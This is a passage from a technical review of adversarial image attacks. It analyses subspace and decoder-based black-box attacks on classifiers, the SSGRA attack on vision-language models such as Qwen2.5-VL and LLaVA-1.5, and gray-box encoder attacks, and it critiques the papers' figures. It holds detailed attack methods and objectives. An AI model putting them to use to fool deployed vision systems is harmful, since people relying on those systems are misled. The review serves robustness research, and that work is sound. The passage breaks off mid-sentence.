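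Each round should bring the image closer to the original while keeping the wrong label. With many perpendicular probes, using only the signs of the slopes lowers the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients by only about a fifth, because the true slopes along random directions are mostly of similar size. The number of dimensions lowers it much more.

### When a subspace saves queries

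Suppose the attacker measures exact slopes along N random perpendicular probes in all d dimensions. The squared cosine between ĝ and g is the share of g's squared length that lies in the span of the probes. By symmetry, each probe captures 1/d of that length on average, so the expected squared cosine is

N/d.

If the attacker instead draws the probes from a k-dimensional subspace V, they can detect only the part of g inside V. That part has a share ρ of the squared length, and each probe captures 1/k of it on average. The expected squared cosine is then

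ρN/k, for N up to k.

After N = k probes, the estimate equals the projection of g onto V. More probes don't improve it, so its squared cosine with g cannot exceed ρ. If ρ is greater than k/d, searching the subspace is initially better than searching the full space by a factor of ρd/k, but the full space gives a better estimate beyond ρd probes.

An ImageNet-sized image has d = 150,528 dimensions. We assume that a learned subspace with k = 9,024 dimensions captures a fraction ρ = 0.3 of the energy. A random subspace of the same size would capture only about 0.06.

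| Probes | Expected squared cosine, full space | Expected squared cosine, subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0007 | 0.0033 |
| 1,000 | 0.0066 | 0.033 |
| 9,024 | 0.060 | 0.30 |
| About 45,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 100,000 | 0.66 | 0.30 |

The subspace starts with a fivefold advantage. Real attacks draw their probes independently, so they overlap slightly. This makes the expected values roughly N/(N + d) for the full space and ρN/(N + k) for the subspace. The subspace value at 1,000 probes is then 0.030, and the crossover moves to about 52,000 probes.

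*QEBA* uses 100 probes per estimate, which is well below the crossover, but the limit on ρ still matters over a whole run. If every move in HopSkipJump lies in V, the final perturbation combines directions in V with whatever remains of the difference between the starting image and the original. For a linear boundary and ρ = 0.3, the shortest perturbation in V is about 1.8 times as long as the shortest one overall, and the extra direction from that difference rarely helps much. An attack confined to V should therefore do better early on, but with enough queries the full-space attack should find a shorter perturbation.

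### Earlier choices of subspace

*AutoZOOM* (2018) addresses the same dimension problem in score-based attacks. Without true gradients, an optimiser's error after T steps shrinks roughly as √(d/T), so the number of steps needed to reach a given error grows in proportion to the dimension d. AutoZOOM draws its probes from the compressed space of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. According to *QEBA*, this autoencoder learns from natural images, whose typical patterns may differ from those of gradients. *Subspace Attack* instead takes its directions from the gradients of surrogate models and queries the victim twice per step.

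*QEBA* tests three subspaces of 9,408 dimensions with HopSkipJump. The first contains 56 by 56 patterns enlarged to full size, and the second contains the low-frequency waves of the discrete cosine transform. Both assume that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. The third contains the leading principal components of 280,000 gradients from five convolutional reference models. Against a convolutional ResNet-18, unmodified HopSkipJump reached an ℓ2 distance of about 12 on 16% of 50 image pairs within 5,000 queries. The three subspaces raised this to 40%, 42% and 36%.

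How much the gradient estimate improves is less certain. With 100 probes, QEBA's theorem gives a cosine of about 0.02 in the full space. The paper reports a captured energy of 0.25 for a 9,408-dimensional subspace (0.5 in its unsquared notation), which should double the cosine to 0.04. However, the paper reports a cosine of about 0.06, above the theorem's maximum of 0.052.

*Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) trained generative models on gradients instead of images. For ImageNet, the training data was 500,000 gradients from five reference models. The decoder, the half of an autoencoder that rebuilds the input, turned random vectors into probes. On ImageNet, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients was only a few hundredths, but attacks made more progress when it was higher.

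Zhang, Li and colleagues studied how large the subspace should be in *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation* (2021). A larger subspace captures more of the gradient but spreads the probes over more dimensions, and they proved that an optimal size exists. Their attack increases the resolution of its probes in steps, tests each resolution on ten validation images and stops when a finer one no longer helps. The selected resolution was 28 by 28 on all four datasets, which is only 2,352 dimensions for colour images.

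They also compared the earlier methods on 50 ImageNet image pairs, attacking two convolutional models. The table gives the share of pairs that reached an ℓ2 distance of about 39, a loose target, within 2,000 queries.

| Source of probes | ResNet-18 (%) | ResNeXt-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full space (HopSkipJump) | 24 | 20 |
| Enlarged small patterns | 54 | 40 |
| Low-frequency waves | 52 | 38 |
| Principal components of gradients | 46 | 36 |
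| Autoencoder trained on gradients | 44 | 28 |
| Progressive GAN trained on gradients | 54 | 42 |

Enlarged patterns, the simplest subspace, need no reference model and performed about as well on ImageNet as the best learned subspace. Learning helped more on smaller or more specialised datasets. On face images from CelebA, the GAN (a generative network trained to produce gradient-like patterns) succeeded on 90% of pairs against ResNet-18, compared with 80% for enlarged patterns. Any new learned subspace therefore needs a comparison with plain enlargement.

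### A decoder trained on another model's gradients

CIVA took its directions from the victim's own gradients, but a black-box attacker has to take them from a different model. Liu and colleagues give the attacker a public reference model and an auxiliary set of images, neither of which has to match the victim. For their main ImageNet tests, they computed gradients on 9,000 validation images with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and attacked other images.

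Individual gradients can fluctuate sharply from pixel to pixel. To pick out the parts that matter most, Liu and colleagues multiply each gradient g by a saliency mask, a map of how much each part of the image contributed to the reference model's decision. They tried four standard methods for making the mask: GradCAM, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP. They then trained an autoencoder to reproduce both g and the masked gradient m, minimising the average of

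(g − g′)² + α(m − m′)²,

where g′ and m′ are the reconstructions and α sets the weight of the masked part. The encoder halves the width and height four times, from 224 by 224 to 14 by 14, and the decoder reverses this.

The attack uses only the decoder. For each probe, the attacker draws a random vector v in the compressed space and perturbs the image with decoder(v) instead of random pixel noise. The rest of the attack stays the same, so the method works with several existing attacks.

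The decoder's outputs don't strictly form a subspace because the decoder is non-linear. The sum of two outputs need not be a possible output, and the outputs may span more dimensions than the compressed space has. The formula with ρ and k is therefore only an approximation here. Liu and colleagues don't report how many channels the compressed layer has, so k is unknown. Zhang and colleagues subtract the decoder's output for the zero vector from every probe, a step missing from the algorithm that Liu and colleagues print. Without this step, a large constant output would appear in every probe, and the probes would partly repeat one another.

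### Results against a vision transformer

Liu and colleagues attacked an ImageNet-trained ViT with three decision-based methods, HopSkipJump, Sign-Opt and RamBoAttack. Sign-Opt searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is nearest, and RamBoAttack adds a search designed to escape poor local solutions. They selected 100 correctly classified images for each victim model and a further 1,000 for the ViT.

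The table gives results with GradCAM masks. Accuracy is the share of images for which the attack found no successful perturbation within the budget. The budget is an ℓ2 norm of 2 for the untargeted attacks and 10 for the targeted one. A norm of 2 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about 1.3/255.

| Attack on the ViT | Median ℓ2 norm, unmodified | Median ℓ2 norm, with decoder | Accuracy, unmodified | Accuracy, with decoder |
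|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1.63 | 1.07 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| RamBoAttack | 1.88 | 1.10 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Sign-Opt | 5.57 | 1.71 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 4.14 | 2.78 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| HopSkipJump, auxiliary images from Caltech-101 | 1.63 | 1.35 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

The decoder improves every attack. It improves Sign-Opt the most, in large part because Sign-Opt is weak without it. Even with the decoder, Sign-Opt needs a slightly longer perturbation than HopSkipJump does alone. The 34% reduction for HopSkipJump better indicates how much the decoder adds to a strong attack. The reduction was similar, at 32%, on EfficientNet, a convolutional network.

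Liu and colleagues say they gave each attack enough queries to approach convergence, but the results suggest that the unmodified HopSkipJump was still some distance from it. A full-space attack can use every perturbation available to a confined attack, so if it had found the shortest one, the confined attack could not have found a shorter one. Paniagua and colleagues' white-box attack needed an average ℓ2 norm of only 0.44 on ViT-B to force a single chosen wrong class, compared with a median of 2.78 for the targeted attack here. The images and possibly the model weights differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that both versions of HopSkipJump stopped far from the shortest perturbation. The decoder's measured benefit is therefore faster progress within a limited number of queries, as the probe formula predicts.

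In Liu and colleagues' plots of accuracy against queries, the decoder versions need fewer queries to reach the same accuracy. They quantify this saving only for a ResNet-50 trained on the bird photographs of CUB-200, not for the transformer. HopSkipJump needed about 10,000 queries to bring the ResNet-50's accuracy down to 0.66 without the decoder, and fewer than 1,000 with it.

The only score-based test used Bandits, the attack from *Prior Convictions*. The decoder reduced the median ℓ2 norm of its perturbations from 10.55 to 4.00 on ImageNet and from 11.18 to 2.73 on CUB-200. The results table doesn't name the ImageNet victim model, so this is not evidence about transformers. Even with the decoder, Bandits needed larger perturbations than HopSkipJump, although scores contain more information than labels. The comparison may put Bandits at a disadvantage, because it normally searches within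 a fixed perturbation budget and Liu and colleagues had to repeat it at different budgets to find the smallest one that worked.

They also report much smaller perturbations than an attack by Esmaeili and colleagues, which exploits low-rank structure in the image instead of the perturbation. On EfficientNet, the median norm was 1.40, compared with 16.33 for the Esmaeili attack. However, HopSkipJump without a decoder reaches 2.05 on the same model, so most of the improvement comes from the choice of host attack.

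### Mismatched reference data and robust victims

The decoder keeps about half of its benefit when the auxiliary images come from Caltech-101, a smaller collection of everyday objects (last row of the ViT table). Liu and colleagues don't state which data trained the DenseNet-121. If it was a standard public copy trained on ImageNet, it was trained on the same data as the victim even in this test.

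With the same auxiliary images and SHAP masks, the median norm against the ViT was 1.26 with ResNet-50 as the reference model, 1.35 with DenseNet-121 and 1.43 with Inception V3. All three are convolutional, so gradients from convolutional networks can help against a transformer. Whether a transformer would be a better reference remains untested.

The tests with more distant auxiliary data used a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on CUB-200, a dataset of bird images. Unmodified HopSkipJump needed a median perturbation norm of 1.81. A decoder trained with ImageNet images and LIME masks reduced this to 0.58. The median was 0.64 with Caltech-101, 0.75 with celebrity faces and 0.79 with photographs of cars, so faces gave 86% of the reduction that ImageNet did. Adding more bird classes to the auxiliary images also helped, but the attack beat the baseline without any.

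The amount of data had a similarly small effect. Decoders trained on 1,000, 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000 images reached median norms of 0.72, 0.79, 0.72 and 0.58. Training on 1,000 images already gave most of the benefit, and the small rise at 3,000 suggests that the differences are partly due to random variation.

These results support the claim that the decoder transfers, but raise doubts about what it has learned. If faces work nearly as well as general photographs, much of the benefit may come from spatial smoothness, which almost all image gradients share. Enlarged small patterns provide that smoothness without a reference model or training, and matched the best learned method on ImageNet in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. Liu and colleagues did not test such patterns, and cite neither *QEBA* nor the autoencoder attack by Li and colleagues. An untrained decoder would be another useful control,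 since its architecture alone gives its outputs spatial structure.

The robust models tested are all convolutional. The first two rows use an ℓ2 budget of 2, and the last two use an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The decoder was trained with GradCAM masks.

| Defence and victim | Accuracy, unmodified HopSkipJump | Accuracy, with decoder |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, ResNet-50 on CUB-200 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Defensive distillation, ResNet-50 on CUB-200 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
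| Salman and colleagues, ResNet-18 on ImageNet | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Chen and Lee, wide ResNet on ImageNet | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Liu and colleagues trained the TRADES model themselves, using a form of adversarial training with a budget of 5. The decoder attack fooled it on half the images with perturbations of norm 0.88 or less, hardly more than the 0.82 for an ordinary ResNet-50. If these figures use the same units, the defence had barely worked, so breaking it is weak evidence about robust models. The decoder's advantage is smaller but more informative on the two ImageNet models, which came from other researchers.

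### Why principal components did so little

Liu and colleagues compared their autoencoder with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Both methods used the same 9,000 DenseNet-121 gradients. PCA did little better than unmodified HopSkipJump. An autoencoder trained only on gradients did clearly better, and adding the masks improved it further. Liu and colleagues conclude that an autoencoder can capture non-linear structure in gradients that PCA misses.

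The reported PCA set-up cannot be quite right. It keeps the top 9,024 components, but 9,000 vectors span at most 9,000 dimensions, or 8,999 if the analysis first subtracts their mean, as PCA normally does. At least 24 of the components must therefore be arbitrary. The number may be a mistake for QEBA's 9,408, but that would also be too large.

Twenty-four stray directions would barely affect the attack. The larger problem is that a PCA that keeps every available component doesn't reduce the span of the gradients. If the attacker samples that span evenly, as QEBA does, weak components receive as many probes as strong ones.

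Suppose 1,000 strong directions hold 20% of the victim's gradient energy and 8,000 weak ones hold another 10%. Spreading 100 probes evenly over all 9,000 directions gives an expected squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients of 0.3 × 100/9,000, or 0.0033. Spreading them over only the strong directions gives 0.2 × 100/1,000, or 0.02, which is about six times higher even though the smaller subspace captures less of the gradient. Liu and colleagues report no test with fewer components.

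A decoder can favour strong directions without discarding the weak ones, because it amplifies some inputs more than others. Let αᵢ be the strength of the probes along perpendicular direction i, and let ρᵢ be that direction's share of the gradient's energy. With few probes, the expected squared cosine is approximately

N · Σ αᵢ²ρᵢ / Σ αᵢ².

If all strengths are equal, this reduces to ρN/k. It rises when the strong probes line up with the large shares. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar theoretical conclusion and use it to explain why the earlier autoencoder succeeded. In their trained GANs, the strength along the true gradient direction was well above the average along the others.

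A linear decoder would also favour the strong directions if it scaled each principal component by its spread. Li and colleagues prove that, for any given linear decoder, some non-linear decoders have a better guarantee, but the guarantee they prove for non-linear decoders in general is worse. They know of no efficient way to find the better ones.

Earlier results also contradict the idea that autoencoders are generally better. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, PCA nearly doubled HopSkipJump's success rate on ImageNet and slightly outperformed the autoencoder. On ResNet-18 it led by only one image pair, so it is safest to treat the two as about equal. Li and colleagues had 500,000 gradients for both methods, over 50 times as many as Liu and colleagues. PCA may need more data than a convolutional network, which assumes spatial structure from the start.

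PCA's failure also casts doubt on the claim that gradients share a low-dimensional subspace. By the probe formula, if sampling evenly from a subspace works no better than sampling from the full space, then ρ is close to k/d, or about 6%, which is what random directions would capture. If so, 9,000 gradients from the reference model together captured almost no more of the victim's gradient than chance. Liu and colleagues had full access to their victims and could have measured ρ directly, but they report neither captured energy nor cosines for any of their subspaces.

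### The argument from the Jacobian

Liu and colleagues justify the search with a proof that adversarial perturbations are "inherently low-rank". They assume that a neural network is piecewise affine, meaning that its input space divides into regions and, within each region, its outputs are a linear function of the input plus a constant. This holds for networks built from convolutions and ReLU activations. Vision transformers contain softmax and normalisation, which are not piecewise affine, so for them the assumption is only an approximation that works for small enough perturbations.

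Next, the proof takes the wrong class with the highest logit and computes the shortest perturbation that makes the model predict it. This may not be the shortest perturbation that causes a misclassification, because another class may be closer in pixel space. If one class trails by 1 and the gap closes at a rate of 1 per unit of perturbation, the distance is 1. If a second class trails by 2 but its gap closes at a rate of 4, the distance is 0.5. The shortest perturbation is still a combination of rows of the Jacobian J, so this flaw does not affect the bound on dimension.

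That bound of 1,000 dimensions on ImageNet holds for a single image, but it is little help to a black-box attacker, who does not know J and so does not know its row space either. Any one gradient spans a single dimension, however many classes the model has, and the attacker still has to find that dimension.

The Jacobian differs between images and between the steps of a single attack. Liu and colleagues conclude that each step stays within at most 1,000 dimensions, but ten steps together may cover 10,000. The attack needs one fixed set of directions that works at every step, for every image and on a model whose internals the attacker has never seen. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that such a set exists, based on similarities between models' decision boundaries. The attack results partly support this hypothesis, but the proof does not. Their proposal to store each perturbation as two thin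 factors also relies on a limit on its matrix rank, which the bound on dimension does not provide.

The number of classes cannot explain why the decoder helped much more on CUB-200 than on Stanford Cars. The datasets have 200 and 196 classes, so the bound is almost the same for both. With GradCAM masks, the decoder reduced HopSkipJump's median norm by 69% on the CUB-200 model, from 2.64 to 0.82, but by only 15% on the Stanford Cars model, from 2.94 to 2.51. The two victims are different convolutional networks, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-34, which may explain part of the gap. Liu and colleagues attribute the large gain on CUB-200 to its especially low rank, which they inferred from its singular values. They report no such measurements for Stanford Cars, which is also limited to a single kind of object.

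## Steering vision-language models towards weak singular directions

The Spectral Subspace Guided Representation Attack (SSGRA), by Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues, perturbs an image so that the model's internal tokens line up with near-null singular directions, which are the directions the model's weight matrices shrink most. The white-box methods described so far instead search for directions that move a model's outputs, usually those with large singular values or large gradients. SSGRA requires only one SVD per weight matrix, not one per image.

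In the vision-language models that SSGRA attacks, a vision encoder turns the image into visual tokens, and a projection module converts these to the width of a language model. The language model processes them with the question's tokens and writes an answer. SSGRA can target weight matrices in all three parts.

### Measuring alignment with weak directions

Let W be a weight matrix with n inputs and right singular vectors v₁ to vₙ, ordered from the largest gain to the smallest. The alignment measure applies the captured-energy formula to the last s of them and averages over the N tokens z₁ to z_N entering W:

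Ψ = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (vⱼ·zᵢ)² / ‖zᵢ‖₂²,

where j runs over the s weakest directions. With 10 weak directions out of 4,096, a token pointing in a random direction scores 0.24% on average.

If W = diag(4, 0.1) and s = 1, the weak direction is (0, 1). The token (1, 0) has Ψ = 0, and W stretches it to length 4. The token (0.6, 0.8) has Ψ = 0.64, and W stretches it to length 2.4. The token (0, 1) has Ψ = 1, and W shrinks it to length 0.1.

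But a high Ψ does not always mean a weak output, because Ψ measures only a share of the token. Changing the token from (1, 0) to (1, 3) raises Ψ from 0 to 0.9, but the output only moves from (4, 0) to (4, 0.3). Ψ and the strength of the output are linked only if the token's length is fixed, because the weak component can then grow only if the strong ones shrink. Many transformer matrices come directly after a normalisation step that roughly fixes the length, but the last matrix of a feed-forward network (the small network that follows each attention layer) usually does not.

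### A two-part objective and a full gradient

SSGRA maximises

−λC + (1 − λ) Σ_m Ψ_m,

where m runs over the selected weight matrices. C adds up the cosine similarities between the clean and attacked versions of every token, after every block of the vision encoder and the language model. This term comes from an earlier method, the Blockwise Similarity Attack (BSA). The weight λ lies between 0 and 1.

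The two terms have very different scales. For a model with 32 blocks and 600 tokens, C includes 19,200 cosines, whereas each Ψ is an average over tokens and contributes at most 1, so BSA would dominate at λ = 0.5. For Qwen2.5-VL, one of the three victim models, tuning selected λ = 0, which removes the BSA term.

For a single token z with weak component Pz and weak share ψ, the gradient of the alignment term is

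∇_z ψ = 2(Pz − ψz) / ‖z‖₂².

This vector is perpendicular to z, so a small step along it rotates the token towards the weak subspace and barely changes its length. Backpropagation then multiplies it by the transposed Jacobian of the token with respect to the pixels. SSGRA is therefore still a full-gradient attack, and the subspace affects only its objective. *VCP-Attack*, by Zhao, Du and colleagues, instead uses principal components to constrain the perturbation itself.

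The attacker starts from small random noise, takes 1,000 steps with the Adam optimiser and clips δ to the ℓ∞ budget after each step. The random start is necessary for the BSA term because every cosine is at its maximum on the clean image, where its gradient is zero.

### Choosing the dimension and the layers

The dimension s must be small enough for Ψ to distinguish between tokens. If s = n, every token scores 1 and the gradient vanishes. If s = 1, the attack targets only one direction, even though W may shrink others almost as much. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues fix s in advance but don't report its value or any tests of other values. Their separate measurements of alignment use the 10 strongest and 10 weakest directions.

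A further problem is that a matrix with more inputs than outputs sends some input directions exactly to zero. The last matrix of a feed-forward network does this because it maps a long vector back to the width of a token. If such a matrix sends 5,000 directions to zero and s is 10, the SVD routine picks 10 of them arbitrarily. A token could then lie entirely in the space spanned by the 5,000 directions and still have a low Ψ.

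The researchers chose the layers by attacking each one separately on a small validation set and keeping those that gave the strongest attacks. This is reasonable for building an attack, but it weakens the results as evidence for a general mechanism, because it excludes layers where weak directions were of little use. The paper does not list the chosen layers. SSGRA also had more settings to tune than its competitors. All methods used a learning rate of 0.001, the best value in a grid search, but the researchers also tuned SSGRA's layers and λ.

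### Results on three models

The experiments covered Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) and LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion). Each setting used 100 ImageNet images and the question "What is shown in the image?". The budget ranged from 0.002 to 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest budget is about half the step between adjacent brightness levels in an ordinary image file, which has 256 levels. Saving the image would round away any smaller change. The published algorithm has no rounding step, so the attacker must be able to give the model unrounded pixel values.

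Six baselines also ran for 1,000 steps. The cross-entropy (CE) baseline raises the loss on the model's answer, which makes it the closest of the six to ordinary PGD. The entropy-guided attack (EGA) makes the output more uncertain. BSA, the Feature Discrepancy Attack (FDA) and the Self-Supervised Perturbation Attack (SSPA) push features away from their clean values, and the Dispersion Reduction Attack (DRA) reduces the variance of features.

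Two scores compare the answer for the attacked image with the answer for the clean image, and lower values mean a stronger attack. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words the answers share, and BERTScore compares the meanings of their words. The table compares SSGRA with the strongest baseline for each score.

| Victim | Budget | ROUGE-L, best baseline | ROUGE-L, SSGRA | BERTScore, best baseline | BERTScore, SSGRA |
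|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.002 | 0.282 (CE) | 0.196 | 0.886 (CE) | 0.816 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.005 | 0.199 (BSA) | 0.010 | 0.845 (BSA) | 0.724 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.002 | 0.439 (CE) | 0.422 | 0.921 (CE) | 0.916 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.291 (BSA) | 0.236 | 0.875 (EGA) | 0.816 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.002 | 0.289 (CE) | 0.407 | 0.886 (CE) | 0.903 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.005 | 0.228 (BSA) | 0.221 | 0.847 (BSA) | 0.849 |

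On Qwen2.5-VL, SSGRA lowers BERTScore by 7.9% to 19.7% and ROUGE-L by 30.5% to 95.6% relative to the best baseline. (The paper reports 97.93% as its largest ROUGE-L reduction, but the scores at that budget, 0.028 and 0.232, give 87.9%.) On LLaVA-1.5, the reductions reach 7.5% for BERTScore and 18.9% for ROUGE-L, although SSGRA does slightly worse than the best baseline on both scores at a budget of 0.0025.

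In the paper's tables for Gemma 3, SSGRA has the lowest ROUGE-L at only two of the seven budgets, and CE is clearly stronger at the smallest budget. These results contradict the paper's description of SSGRA as consistently the strongest attack on that model. At the larger budgets, SSGRA and BSA perform so similarly that the weak directions may be adding little.

The Qwen2.5-VL scores also suggest that SSGRA stops the model from writing coherent answers, which is a serious failure but different from confidently describing the wrong object. Two unrelated English descriptions normally share a few common words, and the best baselines level off at a ROUGE-L of about 0.2, whereas SSGRA's score of 0.010 means almost no overlap. In one published example, the model's answer to a picture of a coast becomes meaningless.

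On LLaVA-1.5, a few extreme scores may account for much of SSGRA's BERTScore gain over BSA. At the largest budget, the mean score is 0.816 for SSGRA and 0.884 for BSA, with standard deviations of 0.214 and 0.019. SSGRA's figures would result if about six of the 100 answers scored zero, perhaps because they were empty, and the other 94 averaged 0.87. Excluding those six would shrink the advantage over BSA from 7.7% to about 2%. On the same assumption, ROUGE-L would still be lower under SSGRA, at about 0.25 against 0.291.

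### Whether attenuation explains the damage

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues propose that tokens in weak directions lose their information as W shrinks them. Their main support is an ablation on Qwen2.5-VL, in which steering tokens towards the strongest directions had only a minor effect, while steering them towards the weakest did far more damage. SVD-based targets are therefore not all equally effective.

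The comparison lacks a control with random directions. Tokens in a trained model may already lie mostly along the strong directions, in which case moving them further that way would change them little. Moving them towards almost any other subspace could then cause a large disturbance, whether or not W shrinks vectors in that subspace. Steering towards a random subspace of dimension s, or measuring the length of Wz before and after the attack, would test this.

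In a second ablation on the same model, the attack is weaker without the alignment term. But λ was 0, so the alignment term was the entire objective, and the ablation must have replaced it with another, presumably BSA. The result therefore repeats the comparison in the main experiment and is not evidence that combining the two terms helps.

The researchers also measured alignment in images attacked with BSA alone, using a budget of 0.005. In two matrices of the language model's feed-forward networks, the gate and up projections, the tokens' share in the 10 weakest directions rose, while their share in the 10 strongest stayed the same or fell. They take this as a sign that ordinary attacks move towards weak directions without being steered there. They did not find the trend in attention layers, and attribute its absence to more complex transformations there. This explanation is unconvincing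 because the query, key and value matrices are linear maps, just like the gate and up projections.

Random scrambling could produce the same trend. Suppose a clean token of 4,096 numbers has 0.01% of its squared length in the 10 weakest directions. If random noise replaced half of the token's squared length, that share would rise to about 0.13%, and the share in the strongest directions would fall. The observed drift would need to exceed the effect of random noise to be evidence of a preference for weak directions. Alignment tracked during optimisation on Gemma 3 showed the same pattern, but the plots cover only two images.

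Residual connections complicate the account as well. In a feed-forward network with gate and up projections, a token h leaves the block as

h + D( act(Gz) ⊙ Uz ),

where z is the normalised copy of h, G and U are the gate and up matrices, D is the matrix that maps back to token width, act is an activation function and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. If z lies entirely in directions that G erases, then Gz is zero, the usual activations are zero too, and the block outputs h unchanged. Complete attenuation therefore amounts to skipping the feed-forward network for that token. Everything in h still reaches the next layer along the skip connection.

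To rotate z into a weak subspace, the attacker first has to change h, and that change also travels along the skip connection into every later layer. The damage may therefore come from the altered h instead of from anything the matrix suppresses, although skipping many feed-forward networks could also harm a model. Switching off the same networks on clean images would help to separate the two effects.

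The theoretical motivation has a similar gap. It draws on inverse problems, which involve recovering an input from its measured output. If W has a gain of 0.001 along a direction, recovering the input's component along that direction multiplies any measurement error by 1,000, so the reconstruction is unstable. A vision-language model only applies W forwards, which makes an error along that direction 1,000 times smaller.

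### Near-null directions across the three models

If weak directions cause the vulnerability, SSGRA should be more effective against models that have more of them. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues counted the non-attention weight matrices whose smallest singular value falls below various thresholds.

| Model | Matrices counted | Smallest value below 0.01 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.0001 | Largest value above 10 |
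|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 245 | 25.3% | 24.9% | 9.8% | 18.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 206 | 29.1% | 27.7% | 12.6% | 19.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 221 | 14.5% | 12.2% | 2.7% | 11.3% |

The paper attributes Qwen2.5-VL's large losses to the model having the highest proportion of near-null directions, but LLaVA-1.5 has the highest proportion at every threshold. Gemma 3 fits the prediction, with the lowest proportion and the smallest gains. With only three models, even a perfect match between the two rankings would happen by chance one time in six, and the models also differ in size, training data and vision encoder.

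The count includes every matrix with at least one near-null direction, so a matrix with one counts the same as a matrix with a thousand. It also evidently leaves out the exact zeros of matrices with more inputs than outputs, because no Qwen2.5-VL matrix is counted below the lowest threshold of 0.000001. The figures don't establish the paper's claim that near-null directions are more common than strongly amplifying ones. The counts fall in that order if "near-null" means below 0.001 and "strong" means above 10, but lowering the near-null threshold to 0.0001 reverses the order in all three models.

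The researchers suggest that controlling small singular values could complement defences such as SpecFormer, which penalises the largest ones. They did not train a model this way. Raising the small singular values would also not change the values that are exactly zero, since these follow from the shape of the matrix.

### What the attack costs

In Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues' table, SSGRA uses 1.31 × 10¹³ floating-point operations (FLOPs) on Qwen2.5-VL, more than twice the 6.14 × 10¹² that FDA and SSPA each use. This contradicts their statement that SSGRA needs fewer FLOPs on this model than every other method. SSGRA does use about half as many as CE, probably because with λ = 0 the computation can stop at the last selected matrix.

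This saving does not extend to the other models. On LLaVA-1.5, SSGRA uses 2.61 × 10¹³ FLOPs, close to CE's 2.69 × 10¹³. On Gemma 3 it uses the most compute of the seven attacks, at 2.60 × 10¹³ FLOPs against 1.96 × 10¹³ for CE. These figures probably describe a single step, since one forward pass through a 7B model with 700 tokens takes about 10¹³ FLOPs. The validation search over layers requires additional compute, but the attacker runs it only once per model.

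On LLaVA-1.5, FDA and SSPA each take 1.14 × 10¹² FLOPs, about 1/24 as many as CE and roughly the number needed for a forward and backward pass through the vision encoder alone. Both are much weaker than CE in these tests, but an attack that could do serious damage through the encoder would avoid most of the language model's compute.

### Gray-box attacks on the vision encoder

Here, a gray-box attacker has the vision encoder's weights but not the language model's. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that white-box attacks need gradients from the full model and labels for each task, so the computation they require grows with the number of tasks. Black-box attacks avoid this but usually need larger perturbations and elaborate methods to make them transfer. *PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the gray-box setting is realistic because developers often reuse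 standard encoders. An attacker can download the encoder even when the rest of the product is private.

*Attacking Gray-Box Large Vision-Language Models with Adaptive SVD-Structured Adversarial Alignment* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses SVD for a targeted attack. The attacker chooses a text and tries to perturb the image so that its features match the text's meaning. Earlier attacks of this type often used a target image, but a text can specify the desired answer more naturally.

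The attack has two parts. The first uses SVD to structure a subspace spanned by the meanings of the target texts, then projects the visual features onto it. The second uses a language model to write extended versions of the target text, then matches detailed visual features to them by optimal transport, which pairs two sets of points with the least total mismatch.

Here the attacker applies the SVD to target embeddings, whereas SSGRA applies it to the victim's weights. In a simple version, the attacker stacks the embeddings of several target texts as the rows of a matrix T and keeps the r strongest right singular vectors. The captured-energy formula gives the share of a visual feature f that lies in their span, and the attacker changes the pixels to increase this share. SSGRA uses the same formula with the weakest singular vectors of W.

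This share cannot be the whole objective because it ignores sign. If f points opposite to a text embedding, it lies entirely in the text subspace but has a cosine of −1 with that embedding. A targeted attack therefore also needs a term that rewards agreement in direction, which the optimal-transport part may provide.

The rank r also matters, because too few directions would blur the target's details and too many would include features unrelated to it. The title describes the alignment as "adaptive", but the abstract gives no rule for adapting the rank. According to the abstract, the attack outperforms existing ones and transfers strongly between models once it adds features designed around CLIP, a widely used image and text encoder. The abstract gives no success rates, budgets or victim models, so it can't be used to compare the attack with SSGRA.

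### T-VSS uses concentrated features for defence

A defender can also search a small subspace. In *T-VSS*, Jang, Seo and colleagues (2026) try to correct CLIP's features after an attack has changed the image. CLIP compares an image's feature vector with the embedding of a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the class with the highest cosine similarity.

They first attacked the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set with PGD. For each attacked image, they made 63 altered views by cropping, flipping and other changes, and subtracted the original view's feature vector from that of each altered view. They then counted how many singular directions were needed to account for 90% of the total squared length of these 63 differences, and repeated the measurement on clean images.

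| Image encoder | Architecture | Directions needed, clean images | Directions needed, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 8.58 | 1.45 |
| ViT-B/32 | Transformer | 10.31 | 2.13 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 8.28 | 3.37 |

Each subspace is computed for a single image from differences between its views, not from the change that the attack caused, so the small numbers for attacked images do not mean that attacks use only one or two directions. The differences are probably concentrated in so few directions because cropping and flipping partly undo the attack. The altered views then all move away from the attacked feature in a similar direction, and this shared movement dominates the SVD. Jang and colleagues also caution that the leading directions are not an estimate of the adversarial shift.

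T-VSS (Test-time Visual Subspace Steering) uses these directions to limit its correction:

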